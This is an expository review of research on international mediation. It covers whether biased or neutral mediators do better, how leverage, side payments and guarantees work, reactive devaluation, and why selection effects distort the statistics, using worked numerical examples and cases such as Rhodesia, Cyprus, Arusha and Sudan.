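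An experiment by Wilkenfeld and others, which Fey and Ramsay also cite, separates information from leverage more clearly. In simulations based on a 1981 border dispute, 212 students at the University of Maryland played the leaders of Ecuador and Peru. Some pairs had no mediator, some had one who could only relay messages and discuss ideas, and some had one who could also change the payoffs with measures such as aid and sanctions. Only the mediators who could change the payoffs shortened the crisis and left the players better off.

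Fey and Ramsay see this as support for their proof, but it fits the proof only partly. Pairs with either kind of mediator reached agreements more often than pairs with none, so carrying messages had some effect. Fey and Ramsay's model leaves out several possible reasons for that effect, such as misunderstandings that a go-between can clear up, or players who give way because a third person is watching.

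### Rules that favour one side

Salamanca studied rules that favour one side, using a model by Mitusch and Strausz in which one party has information that the other needs before making a decision.

Suppose that a government must decide how many battalions to station in a province, and only the provincial council knows whether the province is calm or close to revolt. The numbers come from an example of Salamanca's, though the story does not:

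| | Chance | Battalions the council wants | Battalions the government wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90% | 0 | 1 |
| Close to revolt | 10% | 2 | 11 |

Each side's loss is the square of the distance between what it wants and what the government sends. If the government learns nothing, its best choice is to send 2 battalions. It cannot rely on the council's word, because a council that knew a revolt was coming would say all was calm to avoid being sent 11 battalions.

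A mediator can improve on this by being deliberately vague. If the council reports a coming revolt, the mediator recommends 3 battalions. If the council reports calm, the mediator recommends 1 battalion five times in nine and 3 battalions the rest of the time. When the government is told to send 3, the chance of revolt is 20 percent, and 3 is its best choice. A council that expects a revolt wants 2 battalions and is equally unhappy with 1 or 3, so it gains nothing by lying. A council in a calm province prefers 1 to 3, so it also tells the truth.

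This rule lowers the government's average loss from 9 to 8. But it raises the council's loss both in a calm province, from 4 to about 4.6, and before a revolt, from 0 to 1. A mediator who wants to help the government will therefore use the rule, while one who wants to help the council will pass on no information.

The mediator's bias matters here because news of a revolt raises the number of battalions the government wants by 10 and the number the council wants by only 2. If the government's figure rose by less than twice as much as the council's, a mediator designed to favour the government would choose the same rule as one designed to favour the council. Neither mediator could help if the chance of a revolt were 20 percent or more.

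### Who writes the proposal

In all these models, a government values an even split the same no matter who proposes it. Real negotiators may value an offer less because an adversary made it, a tendency called reactive devaluation. This gives mediators a reason to put forward proposals under their own names.

In the 1980s, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked passers-by in the San Francisco area about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. They attributed the same plan to President Ronald Reagan, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev or unnamed policy analysts. Ross describes the results in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995). When people thought the plan was Reagan's, 90 percent considered it even-handed or favourable to the United States. The figure was 80 percent for the analysts and 44 percent for Gorbachev.

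Support for the plan was therefore 36 percentage points higher when it was attributed to a neutral author than to an adversary, and only 10 points lower than when it was attributed to the respondents' own president. This matters to a mediator, who has to persuade both sides to accept the same text. If Soviet citizens had reacted in the same way, a plan from either leader would have had the support of 90 percent of that leader's own public and 44 percent of the other, while a plan from the analysts would have had the support of 80 percent of both.

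These figures probably overstate what a neutral foreign mediator would gain. Americans who heard about unnamed analysts may well have assumed the analysts were American. The respondents were also giving opinions on a plan, and did not have to negotiate it or live with the result.

Ifat Maoz, Andrew Ward and colleagues found the same tendency in a continuing conflict, in *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (2002). Israeli Jews rated an Israeli government proposal less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. This confirms that attributing a proposal to an adversary can make it less appealing, but the study compared only the two sides, so it does not show how much a neutral author would help.

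A party can reasonably think less of an offer because it comes from an adversary. Gorbachev was unlikely to propose cuts that he thought would weaken the Soviet Union, so his support for a plan was some evidence that it was worse for the United States than it looked. A mediator's proposal does not give this reason for doubt, provided that the parties believe the mediator wrote it and does not favour the other side. If one party thinks the mediator is its adversary's friend, or that the adversary supplied the draft, it will probably treat the proposal much as it would treat one from the adversary.

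Ross describes another cause of devaluation that neutral authorship does not remove. During a campaign for Stanford University to sell its investments in companies that did business in South Africa, researchers asked students to compare two compromise plans. Students thought less of whichever plan they believed the university was about to adopt. If people value a concession less once they can have it, a mediator's proposal may lose some of its appeal as soon as the other side accepts it.

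## Pressure, payments and guarantees

A mediator with money, weapons or troops can change what the parties gain by making a deal and what they lose by breaking one. Zartman and Touval argue that parties accept a mediator more for this leverage than for its neutrality. Each party welcomes a mediator that can put pressure on its opponent, but objects when it is pressured itself.

However, mediators without leverage carry out a substantial share of mediation efforts, according to *Intervention without leverage*. They may be chosen because the great powers want them. The parties may also be hedging their commitment to the peace process, since they can back out more freely if the mediator can't punish them.

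### Where leverage comes from

In the cases that Zartman and Touval studied, mediators' leverage came mostly from the parties' own need for a way out of the conflict. Kosygin used that need at Tashkent by threatening to call off the mediation. A mediator can also threaten to shift its support toward one side. At the Lancaster House talks on Rhodesia in 1979, the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, threatened to back the "internal settlement", a deal between the white government and moderate black leaders that left out the guerrillas. Another option is to offer or withhold side payments, which are benefits from outside the dispute. Kissinger offered economic aid to Rhodesia's white settlers, and the Organization of American States told quarrelling members that they would get no development funds until they settled.

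These methods have limits. A mediator can spend its aid only once, and it loses a way to influence a party if it suspends ties with it. A party under heavy pressure may decide to do without the aid or stop accepting the mediator. A mediator also cannot safely promise one side more than it can get from the other, so weak influence over either party limits what it can do with both.

*Soft Power, Bias and Manipulation of International Organizations in International Mediation* (2015) argues that pressure does not always require wealth. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, can give or withhold its approval of how a government treats prisoners. Zartman and Touval think this is enough pressure because governments seldom regard such humanitarian questions as vital.

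Even Zartman and Touval say that a mediator must be able to tilt toward one party without seeming to take sides, and that it should present side payments, which are meant to buy consent, as part of the general settlement. Tilting without seeming to take sides is hard, because a threat to tilt works only if the threatened party believes that the mediator might join its opponent.

### How a payment or a guarantee makes a deal possible

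The oilfield dispute shows what a side payment can do. Suppose both governments are overconfident, and each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning the whole field, worth 100. War would cost A 20 and B 10, so A expects 50 from fighting and B expects 60. Together they want at least 110, but the field is worth only 100, so no division of it can satisfy both.

Now a mediator offers aid worth 20, half to each government, if they sign. With a 45–55 split of the oil, A gets 55 and B gets 65 including the aid, which is 5 more than each expects from war. Any aid package worth more than 10 would make some deal possible, even though the mediator has not changed either government's mind about who would win.

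A mediator that favours A could also reach the same result by proposing a 55–45 split of the oil and giving all the aid to B. A would still get 55 and B 65. A partisan mediator can therefore obtain the terms its favoured side prefers and compensate the other side with its own money. But if the aid later stops and both governments are still overconfident, they will again prefer war.

A guarantee deals with the commitment problem described earlier, in which B refuses to withdraw from the hills because A would then expect 70 from war and only 50 from an even split. An outsider can change this by threatening to cut off aid that A already receives, or by putting its own troops in the hills:

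| Arrangement after B withdraws | Value of war to A | Would A keep the even split? |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 70 | No |
| A distant state is certain to cut off aid worth 10 | 60 | No |
| A's ally has a 25% chance of cutting off aid worth 40 | 60 | No |
| A's ally has a 75% chance of cutting off aid worth 40 | 40 | Yes |
| B's ally sends troops, which lowers A's chance of winning from 90% to 60% | 40 | Yes |

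A gains from a credible threat against itself. Without one, B fights now, and A expects only 30.

The distant state fails because it gives A so little that losing it would not matter. A's ally gives enough, but B has to believe that this ally would punish A. With aid worth 40, the threat works only if the chance of punishment is above one half. A mediator close to one side thus has more to withhold but can also be less willing to do so. Troops from B's ally avoid this problem, as long as B trusts them to stay.

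*Window for Peace* (Dwyer, 2017) divides outsiders' guarantees into verification of compliance, operational support and enforcement, and notes that scholars had not systematically studied how outsiders come to give these guarantees and then fulfil them. Threats can also help earlier. *Committing to Bargain*, a dissertation on civil wars that states mediated between 1945 and 1999, finds that parties were more likely to start talks and reach bargains when a mediator was able and willing to punish bad faith.

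### Getting concessions from an ally

Zartman and Touval say a mediator "delivers" an ally when it persuades that ally to make concessions. The prospect that Britain and the United States might deliver the white settlers made their mediation in Rhodesia look promising to African nationalists, who suspected both countries of sympathising with the settlers. Carnevale and Choi likewise argue that a mediator's close cultural ties to one side can strengthen the belief that it will produce concessions. They add that a mediator closer to one side is especially effective when it behaves even-handedly.

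The United States both pressured and rewarded Israel. After talks on a second Israeli withdrawal in the Sinai broke down in 1975, it announced a reassessment of its Middle East policy, delayed military deliveries and put off considering new aid. Zartman notes that it also reassured Israel with arms while getting it to withdraw from territory in the Sinai and the Golan. The United States could use this relationship both to ask for withdrawal and, by supplying arms, to make it less dangerous for Israel.

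In Cyprus, mediators thought to favour one side failed to secure that side's agreement. Turkey believed that the European Union and, to a lesser extent, the United Nations favoured the Greek Cypriots, and so expected them to help get the Greek Cypriots to agree to terms that Turkey could accept. The United Nations mediators produced such terms but could not persuade the Greek Cypriots to accept them. The European Union was unwilling to try. It had already promised Cyprus membership without requiring a settlement, so it had nothing left to offer, and Greece could threaten to use its veto. The mediators' leanings only confirmed Turkey's suspicions.

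Zartman concludes that mediators should concentrate on delivering concessions rather than on avoiding bias. He thinks Norway's effort to appear impartial in Sri Lanka distracted its mediators from using their ties to get an agreement. That is hard to verify, because nobody knows whether the Tamil Tigers would have conceded more if Norway had openly favoured them. Zartman still expects mediators to carry messages honestly and provide balanced benefits, which amounts to requiring impartial conduct.

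### What biased mediators put into peace agreements

An ally can protect its side through the terms of the agreement as well as with arms. In *Who Brings Which Peace?*, Svensson (2009) studied 124 peace agreements from civil wars between 1989 and 2004 and found that those reached with biased mediation were more likely to include power sharing, third-party security guarantees and provisions on justice.

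Svensson judges a mediator's bias by whether it had previously supported one of the sides. If several mediators took part and any one of them was biased, he counts the whole effort as biased. He also separates mediators by which side they had supported:

- Mediators who had supported the rebels tended to produce political power sharing, which gives former opponents a place in government, and security guarantees from third parties.
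- Mediators who had supported the government tended to produce amnesties for the government's side and territorial power sharing, which gives a region some control over its own affairs.

Most of these terms fit the idea that mediators protect their friends. Rebels who give up their weapons need outside guarantees more than a government that keeps its army does, and officials who fear prosecution want an amnesty. Territorial power sharing looks more like a concession that the government makes because its friend persuaded it. In earlier work on civil wars from 1989 to 2003, Svensson also found that mediators biased toward governments were particularly effective at producing settlements. He argues that rebels can ease the government's fear of being exploited by accepting its friend as mediator.

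Svensson argues in his project report, *Luxory of Choice*, that neutral mediators are too eager for an agreement because they suffer when a war continues but have no particular preference about the terms that end it. They therefore hurry the parties, while biased mediators hold out for terms that protect their side.

This explanation is plausible, but the pattern of terms is only indirect evidence for it. A direct test would compare how long talks lasted, or how hard mediators pushed for a quick end. Svensson's classification also identifies only mediators without a record of supporting either side, and they may still care a great deal about the terms. The United Nations, for example, refuses to endorse amnesties for the gravest crimes.

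Svensson counts mediation as biased when a neutral organization works alongside the government's ally, and also when each side has an ally among the mediators. He acknowledges that neutral and biased mediators may be particularly effective together, so some of the apparent advantage of bias could come from combining mediators.

The parties may also choose a biased mediator because they already expect an agreement to require large concessions. Svensson argues that this expectation gives governments or rebels reason to seek a mediator who will look after their interests. The expected terms would then influence the choice of mediator, in addition to any influence the mediator has on the terms.

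### Whether the deals last

When a mediator presses its friend's opponent, the opponent may sign an agreement that it intends to break. Afa'anwi Che, writing in E-International Relations, makes this objection to Svensson's work. Che argues that biased mediators are more inclined to defend their side than to persuade it to make concessions, so the other side gains less, feels that the process was unjust, and may reject the agreement or return to war.

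Che's main example is the Arusha peace process of 1992–93, in which Tanzanian mediators tacitly supported Rwanda's Tutsi rebels. The agreements gave the rebels places in the government and the army. The Hutu government, left with marginal ministries, dismissed the agreements as "scraps of paper" and resorted to genocide. The case is a serious problem for judging agreements by their provisions, because the Arusha accords included power sharing, which Svensson counts as a sign of quality. It is much weaker evidence that bias caused the collapse, since members of the Hutu government might have rejected the same terms from a neutral mediator.

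A mediator's promise to enforce an agreement does not always help. Che argues that African regional organizations often lack the troops and equipment to enforce agreements, so their promises deter few discontented parties. France had the troops and equipment in Côte d'Ivoire, where it brokered a ceasefire and patrolled the zone between the two sides, but President Laurent Gbagbo's forces still attacked French bases.

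Pressure on one party can also alienate others. Zartman reports that mediators in Darfur had leverage over the Sudan Liberation Movement faction led by Minni Minawi and got it to agree to a deal. The deal excluded a rival faction and another rebel group, the Justice and Equality Movement, and weakened the mediators' leverage over both.

Che cites a 2006 study by Kyle Beardsley and colleagues against Svensson's findings, as evidence that neutral mediators do more for lasting peace. But Che equates neutral mediation with facilitation, meaning help with communication and dialogue, and biased mediation with manipulation. A rich state with no favourite can threaten sanctions, while a poor neighbour with a clear favourite may only be able to carry messages. Comparing mediators' methods therefore does not show whether their bias made agreements more or less durable.

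Svensson's case for durability is also indirect. He shows that biased mediation tends to produce certain terms, and relies on earlier research that associates those terms with lasting peace. *Mediated War and Civil War*, an unsigned overview of the literature, offers some support for the second step, citing work by Fortna that associates peacekeeping with longer periods of peace after civil wars. But a written guarantee is not the same as deployed peacekeepers, and an agreement whose provisions a powerful outsider insisted on may not last as long as one whose parties wanted them.

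### Friends on both sides

If a deal fails when only one party has a friend among the mediators, a possible remedy is to add a friend of the other party. Zartman and Touval described something similar in the Organization of African Unity, whose members often mediated through special commissions. The parties informally influenced who served on a commission, and its members tended to protect their friends, so commissions were often balanced groups of partisans rather than impartial people.

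Balanced mediation of this kind can protect both sides in ways that a single neutral mediator cannot. In the oilfield dispute, troops from B's ally can protect B after it withdraws from the hills. But A may fear that B will spend its half of the oil revenue on weapons, and those troops do not reassure A. If A's own ally also takes part and promises to defend it, both governments have some protection. The two allies' leanings would average zero, the same as a neutral mediator's, but each ally has a reason to protect one side that a neutral mediator may lack.

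*Multiparty Mediation*, Menninga's doctoral dissertation, describes how each side benefits from having a mediator of its own, which it trusts to look after its interests during the talks and which may protect it if the other side breaks the agreement. This matters in civil wars because the government and the rebels can both fear that the other will not keep the agreement, and a mediator that reassures one may alarm the other.

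Menninga tested the idea on mediation attempts in civil wars between 1989 and 2005. On her measure, a team is balanced if it includes friends of both the government and the rebels. She found that balanced efforts were more likely to produce an agreement, and that the strength of this effect depended on the number of mediators. Balance also affected whether the agreement stopped the violence, but not in the way she had expected. Her evidence that balance helps parties sign is therefore clearer than her evidence that it keeps the peace, although she emphasises protection after the signing in her theory.

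Balance requires at least two mediators, which can cause problems. Parties may shop around for the best terms, mediators may send conflicting messages, and each may leave the hard work to the others. Menninga (2020), in *Complementary mediation*, studied 312 mediation efforts from 1989 to 2006 and found that additional mediators reduced the chance of success, other things being equal, but that coordination among them offset much of this effect. An agreement was most likely when mediators combined material power with softer forms of leverage. An ally that can threaten to cut off weapons may therefore do better with a partner whose influence comes from knowing the parties well.

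Several mediators may also be necessary when no single one has enough influence over all the parties. In the talks on Namibia during the early 1980s, the United States offered South Africa several inducements, including the withdrawal of Cuban troops from neighbouring Angola. According to Zartman and Touval, the effort stalled because the United States could not get the Angolan government to agree. In December 1988, Angola, Cuba and South Africa signed a settlement that gave Namibia its independence. Vuković (2013), in *Analysis of multiparty mediation processes*, treats the settlement as a success for mediation by several parties.

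A single international organization can have ties to both sides of a conflict because its members may support different parties. *Leanings and Dealings* examined all civil wars that such organizations mediated between 1975 and 2004. Organizations whose member states supported both sides did better than those whose members were disinterested. This is close to Menninga's result, although here the opposing interests are within one mediator. Organizations with significant trade leverage also had more success. The study found that international organizations seldom have a neutral relationship with the parties to a civil war, which undermines the assumption that an organization is neutral because no single state controls it.

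However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of balance. When foreign governments support both sides, neither may be able to win, and a stalemate gives both a reason to negotiate no matter who mediates. Those governments can also end the war by cutting off weapons, with or without a mediator.

The ties of an organization's members do not always help it. Gartner and Premack (2014), in *Mitigating Conflicts of Interest in Regional Governmental Organization Civil War Mediation*, treat those ties as a conflict of interest that regional organizations need to manage. They argue that bias makes these organizations unattractive as mediators, so they end up with the most intractable wars. Whether the ties help may depend partly on whether the members' interests offset one another. In the Cyprus dispute, Greece had a veto as a member of the European Union, and Turkey, which was not a member,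 could not oppose it there.

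## What the statistics show, and how the choice of mediator distorts them

Comparing the records of biased and neutral mediators may not show which kind does better, because mediators choose which wars to work on and the parties choose which mediators to accept. If one kind usually gets the harder wars, it will look less effective than it is. Researchers call this a selection effect.

Suppose that a neutral mediator and a biased one have each worked on 100 disputes, some of them hard to settle and some easy. The numbers are invented:

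| | Neutral mediator | Biased mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Hard disputes settled | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Easy disputes settled | 16 of 20 (80%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| All disputes settled | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

The neutral mediator settled a larger share of both hard and easy disputes than the biased one, but its overall settlement rate was lower because most of its disputes were hard. If each had mediated 50 hard disputes and 50 easy ones, the neutral mediator would have settled 55 and the biased one 45.

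Researchers can correct for this if they know which disputes were hard. Usually they have to guess from signs such as the number of deaths or the length of the war. Suppose they classify a dispute correctly 80 percent of the time. Among the disputes that look hard, the neutral mediator will have settled 33 percent and the biased one 45 percent. Among those that look easy, the figures will be 55 and 67 percent. The biased mediator still appears better by 12 percentage points in both groups. With these numbers, researchers would have to classify disputes correctly about 94 percent of the time before the comparison favoured the neutral mediator.

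If biased mediators instead got most of the hard disputes, the same arithmetic would make them look less effective than they are.

### Do mediators get the hard cases?

International disputes end in peace treaties less often when a third party mediates than when the parties negotiate directly, and mediated settlements are more likely to fail. Gartner and Bercovitch argue in *Overcoming obstacles to peace* that mediators get the tougher disputes, whose settlements tend to be short-lived, but that mediation itself makes settlements last longer by helping to resolve the underlying issues.

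Parties to a dispute are reluctant to let an outsider into their affairs, so they tend to negotiate alone while they think they can succeed. Mediators therefore get mostly tough disputes, in which direct talks have failed or looked hopeless. When researchers allow for this difficulty, they find that mediation is an effective way of making peace.

That result concerns mediators in general. Difficulty distorts a comparison between biased and neutral mediators only if one group gets harder conflicts than the other. Gartner and Premack argue that biased regional organizations end up with the most intractable wars, in which the costs are high, victory is unlikely and the parties have few other ways out. A regional organization may have strengths, such as a shared culture and a long-term interest in the area, but these are hard to see in its record if it gets the worst wars. If Gartner and Premack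 are right, simple comparisons underrate at least this kind of biased mediator.

Other evidence suggests that mediation is sometimes used in the more promising disputes. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues studied claims to territory, rivers and sea areas in the Western Hemisphere between 1816 and 2001. They conclude that parties and mediators have some foresight and use mediation when it is most likely to succeed.

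These two findings are compatible. Parties want help most when they are stuck, while mediators prefer to work where they expect to succeed. Which matters more may depend on the kind of dispute. Two governments can quarrel over fishing waters for years without anyone being killed, so they can wait for a good moment to bring in a third party, while people in a civil war have less time.

Mediators may also differ in how selective they are. Crescenzi and colleagues found that democracies mediate more often and more successfully than other states, which they attribute to the penalties democratic leaders face for deceit. But democratic leaders also face penalties for failure, so they may prefer easier disputes. Norway grew worried about its part in the Sri Lankan peace process after full-scale war returned in 2006, partly because further failure could damage its reputation as a patient mediator.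 A government that avoids mediating in hopeless wars will have a better record than an equally skilled one that doesn't.

### Who offers to mediate

Crescenzi and colleagues describe a dilemma for would-be mediators. Parties are more willing to use a mediator they think is impartial, but Kydd argues that an impartial mediator who wants peace cannot give a credible warning. Biased mediators can succeed, but parties are less willing to use them.

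Crescenzi and colleagues address this problem by adding a penalty for lying to Kydd's model, which rises with the size of the lie and the chance that someone will expose it. In the earlier example of Kydd's model, a mediator who wanted only peace gained 5 by falsely warning that player 2 would fight. If exposure would lower that mediator's payoff by 20, it does better to tell the truth whenever the chance of exposure is above 25 percent. If a war would lower its payoff by 60 instead of 30, it gains 10 from the lie, and the chance of exposure has to be above 50 percent. So the mediators who suffer most from a war are the hardest to keep honest. Small lies are also hard to deter, because the penalty for being caught in one is small.

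Crescenzi and colleagues expect exposure to be more likely where the press is free. Their oldest example is R. M. Walsh, an American special envoy assigned to mediate between Haiti and St. Domingo. In 1852 the Senate demanded the details of his assignment, President Fillmore released them, and the *New York Times* printed them in full. Walsh's instructions were to remain neutral, but they also set out when he should threaten Haiti with a French and British blockade. Publication made it harder for him to mislead the two sides about what Washington wanted. It would have done much less to expose a lie about how willing either side was to fight, the kind Kydd models.

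Crescenzi and colleagues found that in the Western Hemisphere, trade and political ties to the parties made a state more likely to mediate, particularly ties to the target of a claim, the state that has to decide whether to give something up. This also complicates the dilemma, because states with such ties should mediate less often if parties mainly want impartial mediators. The finding fits Kydd's view that a party listens to its friends. It could equally mean that friends are more willing to offer help, since the data record which states mediated, and a state mediates only if it is willing and the parties let it.

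Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to take it on. A government with interests in a war has much more reason to spend time and money on mediating than one without. If biased mediators are also less effective, as Beber claims, the more effective third parties will tend not to get involved.

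Suppose ten governments could mediate in a war. Five have no stake in it, and each would have a 50 percent chance of success but only a one-in-ten chance of offering. The other five have a stake, and each would have a 30 percent chance of success and a one-in-two chance of offering. If the parties pick at random from the governments that offer, and many such wars occur, about five in every six mediators will be biased and mediation will succeed about a third of the time. It could have succeeded half the time if the governments with no stake had been willing to mediate.

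Beber's conclusion depends on the claim that biased mediators are relatively ineffective, which he supports with qualitative evidence meant only to show that it is plausible. His selection effect isn't further evidence that bias does harm, because he assumes the harm in deriving the effect. If biased mediators were more effective, the same difference in motives would make the better mediators more likely to mediate.

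Motive may also affect how well a mediator performs once it is mediating. Lee (2013), in *Mediator Impartiality and Mediator Interest*, a dissertation on mediation by states, finds that the chance of success depends on the sum of a mediator's impartiality and its interest, not on either one alone. An interested but partial state might then do as well as an impartial state with little interest, and a researcher who compared them only by their bias would conclude that bias made no difference.

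### Why a party accepts a mediator who leans against it

A party may accept its opponent's friend as mediator because it hopes the friend will extract concessions from the opponent, or because refusing would make it look weak. *Biased Mediation* (2024) adds another reason. In its model, parties accept a biased mediator if the bias is not too strong, because the mediator's best strategy gives the favoured party a larger share of what is in dispute and the other party a higher chance of a peaceful settlement.

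Suppose that government B expects a war over the oilfield to be worth 30 to it. A neutral mediator offers B an 80 percent chance of a settlement worth 50. Counting the risk of war, that averages 46. A mediator that favours A offers B a settlement worth only 48, but with a 90 percent chance of reaching it. That averages 46.2, so B does slightly better with the biased mediator.

This is possible even though A and B either both settle or both fight. Each government judges its chances knowing its own strength, and the mediator's decision to continue or walk out can depend on who claims to be strong. A mediator that favours A might, for instance, walk out less often when B claims to be strong and more often when A does. The overall risk of war could stay the same while a strong B faced less of it and a strong A faced more. A strong A might accept the higher risk in return for better terms.

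In the model, therefore, accepted mediators are equally effective whatever their bias. The model also suggests why statistics could mislead people about strong bias. If parties refuse every mediator whose bias exceeds some limit, the records of mediation contain only those below it. A researcher who finds no effect of bias in these records has learned nothing about the mediators the parties refused, and so cannot safely advise a government to send a strongly partisan envoy.

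The limit may depend on which side the mediator favours. Chen (2019), in *Disentangling bias*, argues that which side a prospective mediator favours can significantly affect whether mediation starts at all, and that research has focused too much on whether mediators are biased and too little on whom they favour. A rising state that wants to change a border and a weaker one that wants to keep it may accept quite different mediators. Researchers who group the friends of either state together as biased mediators would miss this difference.

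### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement about bias comes from comparing studies that address different questions. In *Bias and the Effectiveness of Third-Party Conflict Management Mechanisms*, Gent and Shannon (2011) found that biased third parties were more likely to use unobtrusive techniques such as good offices, in which an outsider helps the parties talk but stays out of the substance. Biased third parties were less likely to use more involved techniques such as arbitration, and their settlement attempts covered fewer of the issues. Gent and Shannon conclude that unbiased third parties are more effective because the disputing sides use them for the techniques most likely to resolve a dispute.

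This could happen even if bias had no effect on a third party's skill. Suppose, using invented numbers, that good offices settle 20 percent of claims and arbitration settles 80 percent, whoever provides them. If unbiased third parties use each method half the time, they settle 50 percent of their claims. If biased ones provide good offices nine times in ten and arbitration the rest of the time, they settle 26 percent.

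The whole gap counts as an advantage of neutrality for a government deciding whether to look for a neutral third party, because neutrality may be what persuades the parties to hand over more of the dispute. But the gap is irrelevant to a government that already has a mediator and wants to know whether that mediator's bias will spoil the talks. Much of the advantage may also come from arbitration, where the case for neutrality is much stronger than in mediation.

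Six studies that people cite on different sides of the debate compare as follows:

| Study | Disputes | What it examines | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savun (2008) | Disputes between states | Whether mediation succeeds | Better-informed mediators do much better |
| Gent and Shannon | River, maritime and territorial claims | Which techniques third parties use | Unbiased third parties are more effective |
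| Beber | Violent conflicts | Who mediates, and how effective they are | Biased mediators are relatively ineffective |
| Crescenzi and colleagues | Similar claims in the Western Hemisphere, 1816–2001 | Who mediates, and whether they succeed | Ties to the parties make mediation more likely |
| Svensson (2009) | Civil wars, 1989–2004 | The terms of peace agreements | Biased mediation produces more protective terms |
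| Menninga | Civil wars, 1989–2005 | Whether talks produce an agreement | Balanced groups of mediators do better |

Several of these conclusions could be true together. A biased mediator might settle fewer disputes than a neutral one but obtain better terms when it succeeds. The clearest conflict is between those who think bias makes mediators less effective and those who agree with Kydd that it can make them more effective.

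Differences between samples explain only part of that disagreement. Civil wars have problems that most disputes between states do not, such as rebels who have to disarm, so an ally's protection may matter more there. But Gent and Shannon studied the same kinds of claims as Crescenzi and colleagues, and they stress the advantages of unbiased third parties, while Crescenzi and colleagues regard their own results as support for Kydd.

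How researchers code bias probably matters more, because the same mediator can be labelled biased under one coding and neutral under another. Savun, whose work Menninga describes, distinguished a mediator's absolute bias, which is its tie to one party, from its relative bias, which is the difference between its ties to the two parties. A state closely allied with both parties has a strong absolute bias toward each but no relative bias. A state that trades a little with one party and not at all with the other has a weak absolute bias, but its ties are unequal. A researcher measuring absolute bias might therefore call the first state biased and the second nearly neutral, while one measuring relative bias might do the opposite. Neither would have measured what the parties themselves believed.

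Researchers have used the same ties to measure both bias and knowledge. Savun included a mediator's alliances and trade with the parties in a measure of how much it knew about them, while Crescenzi and colleagues used alliances and trade to capture the kind of closeness that Kydd calls bias. An ally's success as a mediator could thus be attributed to either its knowledge or its partiality, depending on the measure used. The large gap in Savun's predicted success rates between informed and uninformed mediators is therefore not an estimate of the effect of bias.

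The way mediators are selected could distort the results as much as the way bias is coded, but the direction of the distortion is uncertain. Gartner and Premack think that some biased mediators end up with the worst wars, which would make bias look more harmful than it is. Svensson argues that parties may also choose a biased mediator when they already expect to make large concessions. The mediator would then get credit for terms that were likely anyway.

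### What a better test would need

Rohner (2022), in *Mediation, Military and Money*, surveyed research by economists and political scientists on outside efforts to end wars, and concluded that "establishing a causal effect of mediation has proven difficult". He names two main problems, measurement and endogeneity, the second of which here means that a war's prospects influence whether it gets a mediator and which one. If it is hard to show that mediation itself causes peace, it will be harder to show what a mediator's bias adds.

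Researchers often try to correct for this distortion by modelling the choice of mediator and the result of the talks together. They estimate which disputes get a mediator and which of those end in agreement, allowing for hidden influences on both, such as a president who privately wants peace. This works much better if they can find something that affects the choice of mediator but has no other effect on the talks.

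Elections in a mediator's own country might help separate the mediator's effect from the effect of how mediators are chosen. Suppose a neutral country and a biased neighbour are the only mediators available, and the neutral country takes on less work in its election years. It mediates 60 of every 100 wars in ordinary years and 20 of every 100 in election years, and the neighbour mediates the rest. If 50 of the 100 wars end in agreement in ordinary years and 42 in election years, then having the neutral country mediate 40 more wars produced 8 more agreements. This gives the neutral mediator an estimated advantage of 20 percentage points in those 40 wars.

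The calculation fails if the election affects the wars in some other way, for instance because the neutral country cuts its aid in those years. It also applies only to wars in which the election changed who mediated. If a war is so bitter that the parties would accept only the neighbour, researchers cannot learn from it how the neutral country would have done.

Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning the third parties themselves, as Oestman and Wilson did with truthful and biased monitors. But the participants were students playing for small sums, with no army to disarm, and the monitors were computers that acted as peacekeepers and did not negotiate a settlement.

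### African mediators and legitimacy

A mediator's origins may matter for reasons other than its bias or power. Duursma (2015), in *African Solutions to African Challenges*, compared African and non-African mediators using data on every mediation effort in Africa's 64 civil wars between 1960 and 2012. A 2020 article with the same title extends the period to 2017.

African mediators usually have less money and fewer troops than the great powers or the United Nations, so they should do worse if success depends on leverage. But Duursma found that they were far more likely to conclude peace agreements, and that their agreements were more likely to last.

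Duursma attributes this to legitimacy, which he defines as the parties' belief that they should comply with the mediator. African governments have long agreed that Africans should settle African conflicts, and he thinks this makes it harder for a party to dismiss an African mediator. A mediator with legitimacy can keep looking for terms that suit both sides after a setback, but no amount of resources can make up for lost legitimacy. Duursma accepts that money and force can be useful, but says they are rarely sufficient.

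Legitimacy in this sense differs from neutrality. A rebel leader may believe that a neighbouring president favours the government and still feel obliged to listen to him, because the region expects it. A distant country may have no preference between the sides, yet have no standing that would oblige either of them to comply. If Duursma is right, some of the success of mediators with close ties to a conflict may come from their standing in the region, and studies that record only alliances and trade would wrongly attribute that success to bias.

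But his statistics compare mediators by where they come from, and African and non-African mediators differ in more than legitimacy. An envoy from a nearby country may know the leaders better, speak a shared language or have to live with the consequences of a bad deal. Selection could also explain the pattern if parties turned to outsiders mainly after African mediators had failed. Duursma's thesis addresses this possibility with a two-step model and a test for endogeneity, but these methods can't separate the effect of a belief that the parties ought to comply from the other effects of being a neighbour.

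For that reason he also studied the peace processes in Sudan, to see how the parties responded to particular mediators. The Intergovernmental Authority on Development, an East African regional organization, led the talks that ended the long war between north and south with the Comprehensive Peace Agreement of 2005. The African Union led the Darfur talks at Abuja, which turned to heavy threats and inducements in their last phase and ended in a 2006 deal that left out two of the rebel groups. Duursma titles his chapter on Darfur "African Solutions Gone Wrong". He does not claim that the two cases prove his theory in general, but they suggest that legitimacy depends on how mediators behave as well as where they come from. A comparison of African with non-African mediators cannot capture the effect of how they behave.

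## Religious mediators in civil wars

In July 1990, delegates from Mozambique's government and from Renamo, the rebel movement it had been fighting since 1977, met in a former convent in Rome. Their host was the Community of Sant'Egidio, a Catholic lay association founded in 1968 to help the poor. The talks lasted 27 months and ended a war that had killed about a million people, according to the Catholic magazine America (2012). Sant'Egidio could not punish either side or protect it from the other. The case therefore gives some idea of what trust in a mediator can achieve without leverage, although governments that had leverage became more involved as the talks went on.

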